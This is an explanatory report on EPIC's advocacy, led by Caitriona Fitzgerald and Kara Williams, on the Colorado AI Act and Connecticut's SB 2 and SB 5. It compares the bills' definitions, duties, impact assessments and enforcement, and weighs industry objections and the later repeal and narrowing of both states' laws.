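# Caitriona Fitzgerald and EPIC on the Colorado and Connecticut algorithmic discrimination bills

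## EPIC and the Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on the artificial intelligence that companies use to decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, is usually called the Colorado AI Act. It shared its design with a Connecticut bill, SB 2, which failed that spring and came back the next year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, supported this kind of bill despite finding serious weaknesses in it. From 2024 to 2026 EPIC tried to strengthen the two states' measures, and later to save them. Colorado repealed its Act before it took effect, and in 2026 both states settled on narrower laws.

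EPIC is a nonprofit founded in 1994 that works on privacy and civil liberties through advocacy, research and lawsuits. Caitriona Fitzgerald is its deputy director and policy director. According to EPIC's profile *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, she leads the development of the group's policy agenda and has testified before Congress and dozens of state legislatures. She has degrees in computer science and law and worked as a staffer in the Massachusetts legislature before joining EPIC full-time in 2015.

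Fitzgerald's closest colleague on state AI bills is Kara Williams, who joined EPIC as a law fellow after finishing law school in 2023. She is now a counsel for state privacy and AI policy, according to EPIC's profile *Kara Williams*. Fitzgerald and Williams both signed EPIC's 2025 Connecticut testimony, but Williams or another colleague usually spoke at the hearings. In Colorado, for instance, EPIC sent Williams and Calli Schroeder, a senior counsel. Fitzgerald therefore did not always voice EPIC's positions herself.

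### What EPIC wants from an AI bill

The fullest statement of EPIC's demands came about five weeks after Colorado's governor signed the Act. In *AI Legislation Scorecard*, to which Fitzgerald contributed, Williams (2024) listed minimum standards under ten headings for lawmakers and journalists to use in judging any draft bill.

Several of them concern who and what a law covers. Williams wants AI defined by its function, by whether a system replaces or affects a human decision, so that the definition covers simple scoring formulas as well as sophisticated models. Williams also wants the duties to apply to every consequential use, even when the AI output is not the "sole" or "controlling" factor. They should fall on both the developer, the company that builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer, the company that uses it to make decisions about people.

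Fitzgerald asks for a ban on discrimination and writes that "a duty of care alone is not sufficient." A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care against a harm. If a company takes sensible precautions and its system still discriminates, the company has violated a ban but probably not a duty of care.

Under the longest heading, accountability, deployers should have independent audits done and carry out impact assessments (written reviews of a system's purpose, data, discrimination risks, safeguards and monitoring) at least once a year. Companies should send the results to the enforcement authority without being asked, publish a plain-language summary, and stop using a system that shows signs of bias until they fix it. People affected by a system should get advance notice, an explanation, a chance to correct their data, human review, and the right to opt for a human decision instead,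 without penalty.

To enforce the law, Williams wants a private right of action, which lets harmed people sue instead of relying on the attorney general. She would limit the right to cure, a period in which a company can correct a violation before the state may act, to violations the company finds through its own testing. The other headings include bans on emotion recognition and social scoring, limits on collecting personal data, data security, and protection for whistleblowers. She also wants developers to get consent from writers and artists, and pay them, before training on their work. No bill discussed here attempted all of that, and the Scorecard is better read as a bargaining position than as a forecast of what a legislature would pass.

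### The problem and the shared draft

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts and did not get it. Her lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (2022) alleged that the only reason was a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. The score counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored a housing voucher that would have covered nearly 70% of her rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, Fortune (2024) reported. In July 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent go forward, according to Cohen Milstein, which also represented Louis. The company later settled and accepted limits on its use of scores.

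The ruling suggests that existing civil rights law can apply to a company that sells scores, though a settlement does not prove discrimination. But Louis had to know about the score before she could sue over it, and many people in her position never find out. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told Connecticut Public that the public has very little insight into how companies use AI in these decisions (*In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*). The Colorado and Connecticut bills were mainly meant to address that lack of information.

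The Colorado and Connecticut bills grew out of a group that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, organised in 2023. About sixty lawmakers began meeting that September, and by October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney wanted states to agree on definitions early, because technology companies had complained about differing state privacy laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded mostly by the private sector, ran the meetings until February 2025. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senate's majority leader, sat on the steering committee (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), and he and Maroney drafted near-identical bills.

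Scherer told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the Colorado bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". The company, Workday, replied that it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both statements can be true, since Colorado's text followed Connecticut's.

EPIC appeared before Maroney's group in January 2025, as the group's members were preparing the next round of bills. EPIC (2025) reported that Williams urged them to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, write broad definitions without loopholes, and include a private right of action. The Colorado Act, already law by then, had none of these in the form she wanted.

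### What the Act covered

Three definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* determined what it covered. One was algorithmic discrimination, which meant any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful different treatment of, or unlawful impact on, people because of their race, age, disability, sex, religion or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" brought in disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others. The word "unlawful" suggested a narrower reading. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, took it as a possible sign that the sponsor meant to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding it.

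The act defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets a job, schooling, housing, health care, insurance, a loan or other financial service, legal help or an essential government service. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one.

A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome, and be generated by an AI system. This included any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. The test was broad, but it excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", a phrase the Act did not define. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Consumer Reports singled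 out the phrase as a potential loophole.

### What companies had to do

Starting February 1, 2026, the act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to shield consumers from any risk of algorithmic discrimination that the companies knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. Most of the act's other duties spelled out what this general duty required.

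A developer had to give its customers documentation of the system's purpose and limits, the general type of data used to train it, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. It also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it learned, from its own testing or from a credible report by a deployer, that a system in use had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. Rice and colleagues record that industry opposed this reporting duty, arguing that a developer cannot easily see what its customers' systems do.

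A deployer had to run a risk management program, which meant written policies, procedures and named staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated also had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

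Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, for what purpose and for what kind of decision. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to state the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, except where an appeal was not in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger life.

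### The impact assessment

The deployer wrote the impact assessment, or hired a third party to write it. Nothing required that third party to be independent in the way an auditor is. To the extent that the deployer reasonably knew or could get the information, the assessment had to contain:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits;
2. an analysis of whether its use posed known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and, if so, what kind of discrimination and what steps the deployer had taken to reduce the risks;
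3. the categories of data going in, and the outputs coming out;
4. an overview of any data that the deployer had used to customise the system;
5. the metrics for judging its performance and known limitations;
6. any transparency measures, including how the deployer told people that the system was in use;
7. the monitoring and user safeguards after deployment, including how the deployer oversaw the system and dealt with problems.

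A deployer had to complete an assessment when it began using a system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. An assessment done after a modification also had to state how closely the deployer's actual use had matched the developer's intended uses. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment completed under another law counted if it was reasonably similar. Separately, the deployer had to review each system every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination.

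The deployer had to keep all its assessments and the related records for at least three years after it last used the system. The attorney general could demand them, and the deployer then had 90 days to comply, but they were exempt from the state's open records law. People scored by the system had no general right to see them.

The Act did not specify how to measure bias. Rice and colleagues point out that this avoided a problem in New York City, where a law on hiring software required particular audits and drew criticism for poor metrics. They also report advocates' objection that the Act gave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair. That objection has some force when the same company chooses the metric, writes the assessment and keeps it private until the attorney general asks for it.

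### Exemptions and enforcement

Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees did not need a risk program, an impact assessment or a public statement if they kept to the system's intended uses and did not train it on their own data. They had to pass on to consumers any comparable assessment that the developer had given them, and they still owed reasonable care, notice, explanation, correction and appeal. The act treated insurers covered by Colorado's separate insurance rules as compliant, along with banks covered by equivalent rules. It also exempted systems with federal approval and some health-care recommendations. Companies could withhold trade secrets, but a deployer had to tell the consumer that it was doing so and on what basis.

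Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, penalties could reach $20,000 per violation. In an enforcement action, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had followed the Act's procedures and the attorney general's rules, unless the state proved otherwise. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and cured the violation through internal review, adversarial testing or user feedback it had invited, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

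The Act gave individuals no right to sue, but it did not affect their claims under other laws, and the presumption did not apply to those claims. Someone in Mary Louis's position could still have sued under housing law. Rice and colleagues considered it an open question whether she could have used the Act's disclosures as evidence in that case.

### A tenant score under the Act

Suppose a landlord with 200 employees buys AI-generated tenant scores from a software company and sets a cutoff of 60. An applicant scores 48. A clerk, who is allowed to override the score but never does, rejects her.

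The Act would have applied to the score because housing is on the list of consequential decisions, and the score comes from an AI system, helps the clerk decide and could change the result. The clerk's freedom to overrule the score makes no difference, because the test was whether the score could change the result, not whether it did. SafeRent's argument that the landlord has the last word would therefore not have exempted the system.

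Before the landlord used the score, the software company would have had to supply its documentation, and the landlord would have needed its risk program and impact assessment. The assessment would have had to address any foreseeable risk that the score would disadvantage groups such as Black or disabled applicants.

The applicant would have learned about the system before the decision. After the rejection, she would have been told that her score of 48 fell below the cutoff, how much this counted in the decision, what kind of data the system had used (her credit history, for example), and which company had supplied it. If the file contained someone else's debt, she could have had it corrected. She could also have appealed and had a person review the decision, since a person is clearly able to read a rental application.

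The landlord could have kept its cutoff, and the reviewer could have rejected the applicant again. If she suspected discrimination, she could have complained to the attorney general, who might not have acted. If the landlord found that the score discriminated unlawfully, it would have had to report this within 90 days. If it had 20 employees instead of 200, the landlord could have skipped the program and the assessment, but it would still have had to give the applicant notice, reasons and an appeal.

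EPIC's assessment of the bill, two days after it passed, fits this result fairly well. In *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024), EPIC found "significant weaknesses" in the bill but also important rights for consumers, and regretted that only the attorney general could enforce it.

### The governor's reservations

The bill passed the Colorado House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Connecticut's version had died after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, but Rodriguez went ahead alone rather than drop his bill. Governor Jared Polis's administration had wanted a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill might have too few guardrails.

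Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the Act on May 17, 2024, but sent lawmakers a letter about his doubts. He objected that it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", whereas laws against discrimination usually deal with intentional conduct, and he urged the legislature to reconsider this before the law took effect. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the law, called the point astute in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. The objection is weaker than it looks, because disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent, is an established part of American civil rights law. The judge in Louis's case had let her claim go forward on that theory ten months earlier.

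Governor Polis also objected that the Act created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, and that differing state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He preferred a single federal law that would override state laws. He signed partly because the Act would not take effect for another 21 months, and he told companies and lawmakers to use that time to revise it.

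## Connecticut SB 2 and the testimony of Fitzgerald and Williams

Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, threatened a veto. Under its original main test, the committee text from the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) covered systems built to make a consequential decision or to be a "controlling factor" in one. By late April, according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the bill instead used "substantial factor" with Colorado's meaning, which required the AI output to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome.

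SB 2 returned in January 2025 as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a narrower test. An output counted only if it "alters the outcome" or served as a basis for the decision. Fitzgerald and Williams responded with written testimony dated February 25, EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), which backs the bill and proposes changes to most of the provisions it criticises. Williams also spoke for EPIC before the committee.

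### What EPIC supported

Fitzgerald and Williams argued that Connecticut residents had no way to know whether a company was using AI to make decisions about their job, home or insurance. They praised the bill for requiring companies to notify people before a decision and give reasons afterwards, and for letting people see and correct their data. They also praised its requirements for public statements and for developers to give their customers documentation, as well as a state programme to help small businesses comply.

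They cited a May 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 US adults as evidence of public demand. In the survey, 72% said they would be uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews, 69% with AI screening tenants, 66% with AI deciding on loans and 58% with AI helping hospitals with diagnosis or treatment. The survey supports two of the bill's rights fairly well, since 83% wanted to know what personal information a system had used about them and 91% wanted a way to correct it. But the survey was national, and it measured discomfort rather than harm. Discomfort with AI-run interviews also doesn't show how people think a legislature should define "substantial factor".

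EPIC also welcomed the impact assessments, which had nearly the same contents as Colorado's. Fitzgerald and Williams expected the assessments to make deployers think about the risks and act on them. David McGuire of the ACLU of Connecticut objected that a company only had to complete the assessment and did not have to fix the discrimination it found, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the committee's record of the hearing. He was right about the assessment provisions, which required only a description of any steps taken, although the separate duty of reasonable care might have forced some response. EPIC had signed a joint statement, published by the ACLU of Connecticut, in which nine groups asked for mandatory mitigation, but EPIC's testimony did not repeat that request.

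EPIC was more favorable to the bill than several of its allies were. The state NAACP opposed the bill unless the committee amended it, and the ACLU, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported it only with changes.

### Which systems the bill would reach

The bill excluded any system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" or to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them. EPIC traced both exceptions to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and thought they did not suit Connecticut, which had a different kind of bill and no privacy law as strong as Europe's. Fitzgerald and Williams feared that a company would claim an exception by calling résumé screening or insurance pricing a narrow procedural task. They asked the committee to delete both exceptions.

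The bill's text supports this fear. The bill also excluded spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The exception for procedural tasks had no such condition. That exception did not cover systems intended to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without enough human review, but a résumé screener usually runs before anyone has assessed the applicants, so this limit would not apply.

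Fitzgerald and Williams used New York City's Local Law 144 to show the effect of loose definitions. The law bars employers from using AI in employment decisions unless they have an annual bias audit done, publish information about it and notify applicants. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and other researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, checked 391 employers and found fewer than 20 with the required audit reports or notices. The study attributed this partly to definitions that let companies decide whether the law applied to them.

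The count does not establish the extremely low compliance rate that EPIC described, because an employer that uses no such tool has nothing to post. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that is breaking the law or one that has decided its tool does not "substantially assist" anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that compliance with a law is hard to check when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. It is much weaker evidence for any particular wording, because companies would also make the first judgment under EPIC's definition.

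EPIC objected mainly to the phrase "alters the outcome". Fitzgerald and Williams argued that it would exclude most of the common ways companies use AI, where a person looks at a score and then decides. Their redraft also covers a factor that "assists in making" the decision. To support the change, they cited experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024. By EPIC's account, the experiments found that AI systems amplify people's existing biases and that people underestimate the systems' influence on them.

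If that holds for landlords and recruiters, a test that depends on what changed a decision is a poor one, because the person who made the decision may be honestly mistaken about what changed it. However, the experiments dealt with perceptual, emotional and social judgments, not companies' actual decisions about applicants. They also support Colorado's wording about as well as EPIC's, since Colorado's test didn't require anyone to prove that an output had changed the decision. EPIC's "or" would also cover an output that helped with a decision but could not have changed it. Workday, the HR software company, complained at the hearing that even the existing definition would cover low-risk tools.

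Fitzgerald and Williams also worried about people rubber-stamping AI recommendations. The bill covered any AI recommendation used "as a basis" for a decision. They expected companies to put a person at the end of the process, perhaps with no power to depart from the recommendation, and then argue that the AI was not the whole basis. Their redraft adds "in whole or in part". In ordinary English, "a basis" already includes a partial one, so the amendment mostly removes an argument companies might have tried.

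The next clause of the Connecticut General Assembly's bill was probably more dangerous, and EPIC's redraft did not address it. The clause excluded an AI output if a person involved in the data processing behind it had "meaningfully considered" the data and had authority to change the output. A company could have had a plausible defence even if the employee with that authority almost never used it.

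### A ban instead of a duty of care

The bill required developers, deployers and integrators (companies that build someone else's AI system into their own product) to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. EPIC objected that this treats discrimination by AI as less serious than discrimination by other means. Fitzgerald and Williams wrote that being careful is not enough in employment or housing, because the law forbids companies to discriminate. Their redraft would bar developers from selling or sharing a high-risk system "that results in algorithmic discrimination" and impose equivalent bans on deployers and integrators.

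The argument is strong when applied to deployers. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact, so a ban would mostly forbid what other laws already forbid. Defences under those laws, such as an employer showing that a rule with unequal effects is a business necessity, would presumably still apply.

EPIC's redraft is stricter on developers because it drops the bill's limit on their duty, which covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses". If a software company sells a sound tenant score and a landlord picks a cutoff that unlawfully excludes disabled applicants, then on a literal reading of the redraft, the company has sold a system that resulted in discrimination. Fitzgerald and Williams do not discuss in their testimony who should be responsible in such a case.

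EPIC also wanted to strike the rebuttable presumptions of reasonable care, which, as in Colorado, favoured companies that had met the other requirements. Fitzgerald and Williams called this a "get-out-of-jail free" card that rewarded companies largely for paperwork, and feared that it would confuse courts in ordinary civil rights cases. Their first point is fair, though it overstates the protection, since the state could still rebut the presumption. The bill already dealt with much of the second by confining the presumptions to the attorney general's own lawsuits, a provision that the Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association praised at the hearing. A ban would have made the presumptions pointless anyway, because reasonable care would no longer have been the test.

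### Appeals, reports and lawsuits

Under the bill, a person could appeal an adverse decision only if it was based on inaccurate personal data. The deployer could also refuse an appeal that was not in the person's "best interest", for instance where delay might endanger someone's life. EPIC saw this as a large loophole because the company would judge what was good for the person it had just turned down. Fitzgerald and Williams wanted to delete the exception and allow appeals against any adverse decision that the person thought was wrong or unfair. They noted that someone the delay would harm can choose not to appeal.

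Developers and deployers had to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, but only if it had affected at least 1,000 consumers, a threshold that Colorado's Act did not have. EPIC supported the reporting duty, which it compared to data breach rules, and asked the committee to remove the threshold. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information warned that developers could exploit the threshold to keep discriminating indefinitely.

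The bill classed violations as unfair trade practices but removed the private right to sue that normally comes with that classification, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Fitzgerald and Williams called this unusual. They argued that companies know attorneys general are short of staff and money, and will take the chance that they won't be caught. Private lawsuits, they said, would make that riskier and spare the state some of the work. They proposed striking the clause that barred private suits and applying the normal remedies of consumer protection law. They did not mention another clause, at the start of the same section, that gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the act and would also have had to be removed.

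Until the end of September 2027, the attorney general also had to offer companies 60 days to fix any curable violation before suing. After that, the offer became optional. EPIC accepted the first year as a reasonable compromise but wanted to strike the optional period, so that companies would not delay complying in the hope of a second chance. Striking it might have changed little, because a prosecutor who can choose whether to sue can usually send a warning first.

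### The tenant score in Connecticut

In the earlier example, a landlord's clerk never overrides the AI-generated tenant score and rejects an applicant who falls below the cutoff. Under the February bill, the landlord could have argued in several ways that the law did not apply, for example that scoring applications is a narrow procedural task or that the clerk would have rejected this applicant anyway because of her income. The better reading is that the bill covered the score, since the landlord used it as a basis for the decision. But the landlord would have been the first to decide whether the law applied, and an applicant who received no notice would hardly have known to dispute it.

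If the landlord had complied, the applicant would have learned of the system in advance, received the reasons for her rejection and seen her data. She could have appealed if the file contained someone else's debt, but not if the debts were her own and unrelated to rent, as Mary Louis alleged about her own score. Discrimination against 300 applicants would not have triggered a report to the attorney general, and she could not have sued under the act herself.

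EPIC's redraft would have changed most of this. The argument about her income would have failed because the score plainly assists the clerk. The redraft would also have removed the procedural exception. She could have appealed whether or not the data was wrong, the landlord would have had to report any discrimination it discovered, and she could have sued. She would still have had to show that the score's effect on a protected group was unlawful, so a landlord could have kept a harsh but lawful cutoff.

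### Objections at the hearing

Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's commissioner for economic development, told the committee that the anti-discrimination provisions were unnecessary, that regulating AI "early" was risky, and that companies might leave the state instead of complying. He preferred to build on existing law and act with neighbouring states, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's report on the hearing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute likewise wanted to give innovators wide latitude and hold them to existing legal standards. EPIC argued in its testimony that people cannot use their rights against a system they do not know about, which answers the point about existing law. It offered little on the risk of companies leaving beyond an assurance that the bill would allow innovation to continue.

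Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut. EPIC gave no estimate, and its amendments, especially private lawsuits, would have added to companies' costs. January also argued that nobody can determine whether a tool or a person caused a discriminatory outcome. That is a problem for the "alters the outcome" test too. Under EPIC's wording, "assists in making," nobody would have had to settle that question to decide whether the law applied. But they would have had to settle it to enforce EPIC's ban, which required showing that the system resulted in discrimination.

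Several groups wanted the law to exempt systems whose decisions a human reviewed. The State Privacy and Security Coalition would have treated a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions, and Hartford HealthCare asked for an exemption for health care organisations with a "human in the loop" policy. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, argued that AI acting alone carries a different level of risk from AI that helps a person. EPIC's warning about rubber-stamping is an argument against these proposals, since a rule that exempted every reviewed decision would have exempted the tenant score.

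The American Staffing Association objected that staffing agencies could not possibly notify everyone whose résumé a system had screened, although it also suggested that a website pop-up should be enough. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association asked for an exemption for small businesses. Unlike Colorado's Act, the bill did not exempt small deployers from any duties. EPIC supported help for small firms but proposed no exemption. Hospitals, banks and private colleges each asked for their own exemptions.

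### From SB 2 to SB 5

The committee approved a substitute bill on March 21, 2025. Its exceptions for narrow tasks and pattern detection no longer applied to systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which resolved most of EPIC's complaint about those exceptions. The committee kept the wording "alters the outcome", the duty of care, the presumptions, the limits on appeals, the 1,000-consumer threshold and the bar on private suits.

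Lamont's own bill, SB 1249, would have funded AI investment, told agencies to publish datasets for AI use, and started work on a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Leads Coalition in Opposing Weak Connecticut AI Bill* (2025) announced a letter against it, which EPIC, TechEquity and Access Humboldt joined. EPIC (2025) objected that the bill put no guardrails on consequential decisions. The bill stated that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, but EPIC replied that this "was never in doubt" and that repeating it might cause confusion. The coalition wanted lawmakers to strengthen and pass a bill like SB 2 instead.

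Craven (2025) reported in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* that the Senate passed SB 2 by 32 votes to 4 on May 14, after its supporters had removed the most disputed parts. The high-risk provisions in the Connecticut General Assembly's Senate amendment required notice, reasons, correction and a limited appeal, but not reasonable care or impact assessments. The list of consequential decisions no longer included private insurance or most private health care. The definition of "substantial factor" improved by EPIC's standards, though the duties attached to it were much weaker. The definition became broader because it returned to Colorado's two-part test and no longer excluded outputs that a person had meaningfully considered. The bill still faced a possible veto from Lamont, who said it could drive startups out of the state. It reached the House calendar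 on May 16, the last action that BillTrack50 lists.

A year later Lamont and Maroney agreed on a different bill. The legislature passed SB 5 on May 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it became Public Act 26-15. Lamont signed it on May 27 according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026), or on May 29 according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont announced the signing on June 2 in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) and described the act as a joint effort by Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong. Its 39 sections also deal with companion chatbots, social media, whistleblowers at AI companies and notices of AI-related layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

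SB 5's rules on automated decisions concern employment. Under the definition Mondaq quotes, they cover technology that processes personal data and produces an output that is a substantial factor used to "make or materially influence" an employment-related decision. Employers that deploy such systems on or after October 1, 2027 must make disclosures about them. Marmor and colleagues point out that these rules require no risk assessments or internal governance, and that the act does not address algorithmic discrimination. The rules would not help a rejected tenant, and only the attorney general can enforce most of the act.

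## Colorado's fight over delay and repeal, 2024 to 2025

Colorado already had a law while Connecticut was still debating a bill, so the two sides in Colorado fought over whether to change, delay or repeal the Act before it took effect in February 2026. Business groups had made most of their arguments in April 2024, when the Colorado bill was still in committee.

### The objections of 2024

Drea Modugno (2024) of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would make Colorado an outlier, that Colorado's economy depends more on technology than Connecticut's, and that start-ups could not afford to comply. In her notes for the hearing, she also criticised the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which then covered anything that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, so a company could have met it without anyone suffering discrimination. Before passing the bill,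 lawmakers changed the definition to require an actual unlawful result.

Chamber of Progress (2024), the technology industry group that later opposed Connecticut's bill, wrote that it is not always possible to find the source of an AI system's discriminatory result or to decide who is responsible for it. The bias may come from the training data, from the person who approves the output, or from somewhere else. The group preferred to strengthen existing civil rights law, which applies whether or not a company uses AI.

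This is a real difficulty for any rule that holds one company liable for a discriminatory result. It is a smaller one for the Act, which gave the developer and the deployer separate duties and required each to take reasonable care. Existing civil rights law has the same difficulty. A rejected tenant who cannot tell whether the score or the clerk was biased will struggle to prove a housing discrimination case.

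BSA, which represents business software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. BSA (2024) praised the impact assessments and the decision to leave enforcement to the attorney general alone. It wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination. It argued that a developer may have no contact with a customer after the sale, and that one customer's discriminatory use does not make every other use discriminatory. The second reason holds for a badly chosen cutoff but not for a flaw in the training data, which could affect every customer.

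### The coalition's proposals and BSA's edits

After Polis signed the Act, he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser publicly promised to revise it. A state task force was due to make recommendations in February 2025, and both sides sent it proposals.

On December 10, 2024, EPIC and 12 other groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, published an open letter, which they announced as a call to strengthen the Act (EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024)). In the letter, which the Consumer Federation of America (2024) also posted, they asked lawmakers to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments and the right to appeal. Their slides for the task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, proposed specific wording. That month, BSA marked its own edits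 on a copy of the Act, which the Colorado General Assembly has published.

| Provision | Coalition | BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Keep the Act's wording. If lawmakers reopen it, cover any system that influences a decision. | Cover only systems designed or modified for the purpose of making a consequential decision. |
| Duty of care | Replace it with a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. | Keep it, along with the presumption of reasonable care. |
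| Impact assessments | Also test whether the system is valid and whether it risks breaking consumer, labor or privacy law. Give consumers the results. | Keep the contents. Require fewer new assessments after a system changes. |
| Exemptions | Exempt fewer small businesses. Allow a cure only for inadvertent violations that affect fewer than 100 people. | Keep the small-business exemption and the right to cure. |
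| Enforcement | Let consumers and district attorneys sue. | Keep enforcement with the attorney general. Drop the reports of discrimination. |

The definitions mattered most, because a company that fell outside them would have had no duties for high-risk systems. BSA's main definition left out systems that were only a substantial factor in a decision. A software company could have sold its tenant score to landlords as advice and argued that the score was never meant to make the decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned about similar wording in an early draft of the bill, because vendors almost always describe their products as tools to assist people.

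BSA, a major industry group, also asked to change the test for a substantial factor from "capable of altering" a decision to "alters the outcome", the wording that EPIC objected to in Connecticut two months later. The match doesn't prove that BSA wrote Connecticut's definition.

EPIC objected to the Act's own provisions on the duty of care, the presumption and enforcement, while BSA mostly wanted to keep them as they were. Industry may have influenced even those provisions when they were first drafted. The Center for Democracy & Technology traced the bill to Workday's model legislation and testified that the Connecticut working group behind the shared draft had four industry representatives and none from labor or civil rights groups.

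The coalition told the task force that many provisions industry now disliked were already compromises. The original bill, for instance, had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", and the final Act narrowed this to trade secrets. Brianna Titone, a House sponsor, likewise told Colorado Public Radio, in *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination* (2024), that supporters had to weigh the bill's benefits against opposition from tech companies.

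### SB 25-318 and the attorney general

Rodriguez introduced a revision, *Senate Bill 25-318*, about a week before the end of the 2025 session. It drew on both sides' proposals. The bill would have widened the impact assessments to cover labor and consumer protection law, and its clause on access for pregnant and disabled people is almost word for word the one in the coalition's slides. It would also have stopped a deployer from using a system it could not accurately explain. For industry, it would have dropped the reports to the attorney general and postponed most duties until January 2027.

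The bill also removed the duty of care, a change BSA had not requested in its edits. The coalition had wanted to replace the duty with a ban, but the bill's summary doesn't mention one, so the advocates would have lost the duty without getting the stronger protection.

It then limited several duties to a narrower group of systems. Deployers would have had to maintain risk programs, complete impact assessments, and offer corrections and appeals only if the AI made the decision or was its "principal basis". An output was the principal basis only if the company used it without meaningful human involvement, defined as involvement by a person who considered the data and had authority to change the outcome.

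In the earlier example, a landlord with 200 employees rejects an applicant because of her tenant score. The small-business exemption in SB 25-318 would have initially covered businesses with fewer than 500 employees, with that threshold falling in stages. The landlord would not have needed a risk program, or had to offer corrections or appeals, until April 2029, provided it used the score as intended and did not train the scoring system on its own data. Even after that, it could have argued that its clerk meaningfully considered each score. The applicant could not have appealed if someone else had already taken the apartment, because the bill excluded from appeal any decision where accepting one person necessarily meant rejecting another.

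Attorney General Phil Weiser opposed both the bill and the law it would have amended. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he called the bill "inadequate" to fix the Act's problems and said that lawmakers had passed the Act too quickly. He suggested that deployers disclose their use of AI but not have to carry out costly impact assessments, and that developers, except start-ups, be responsible for any assessments. He warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office, and he asked for a one-year delay if lawmakers could not fix the bill in time.

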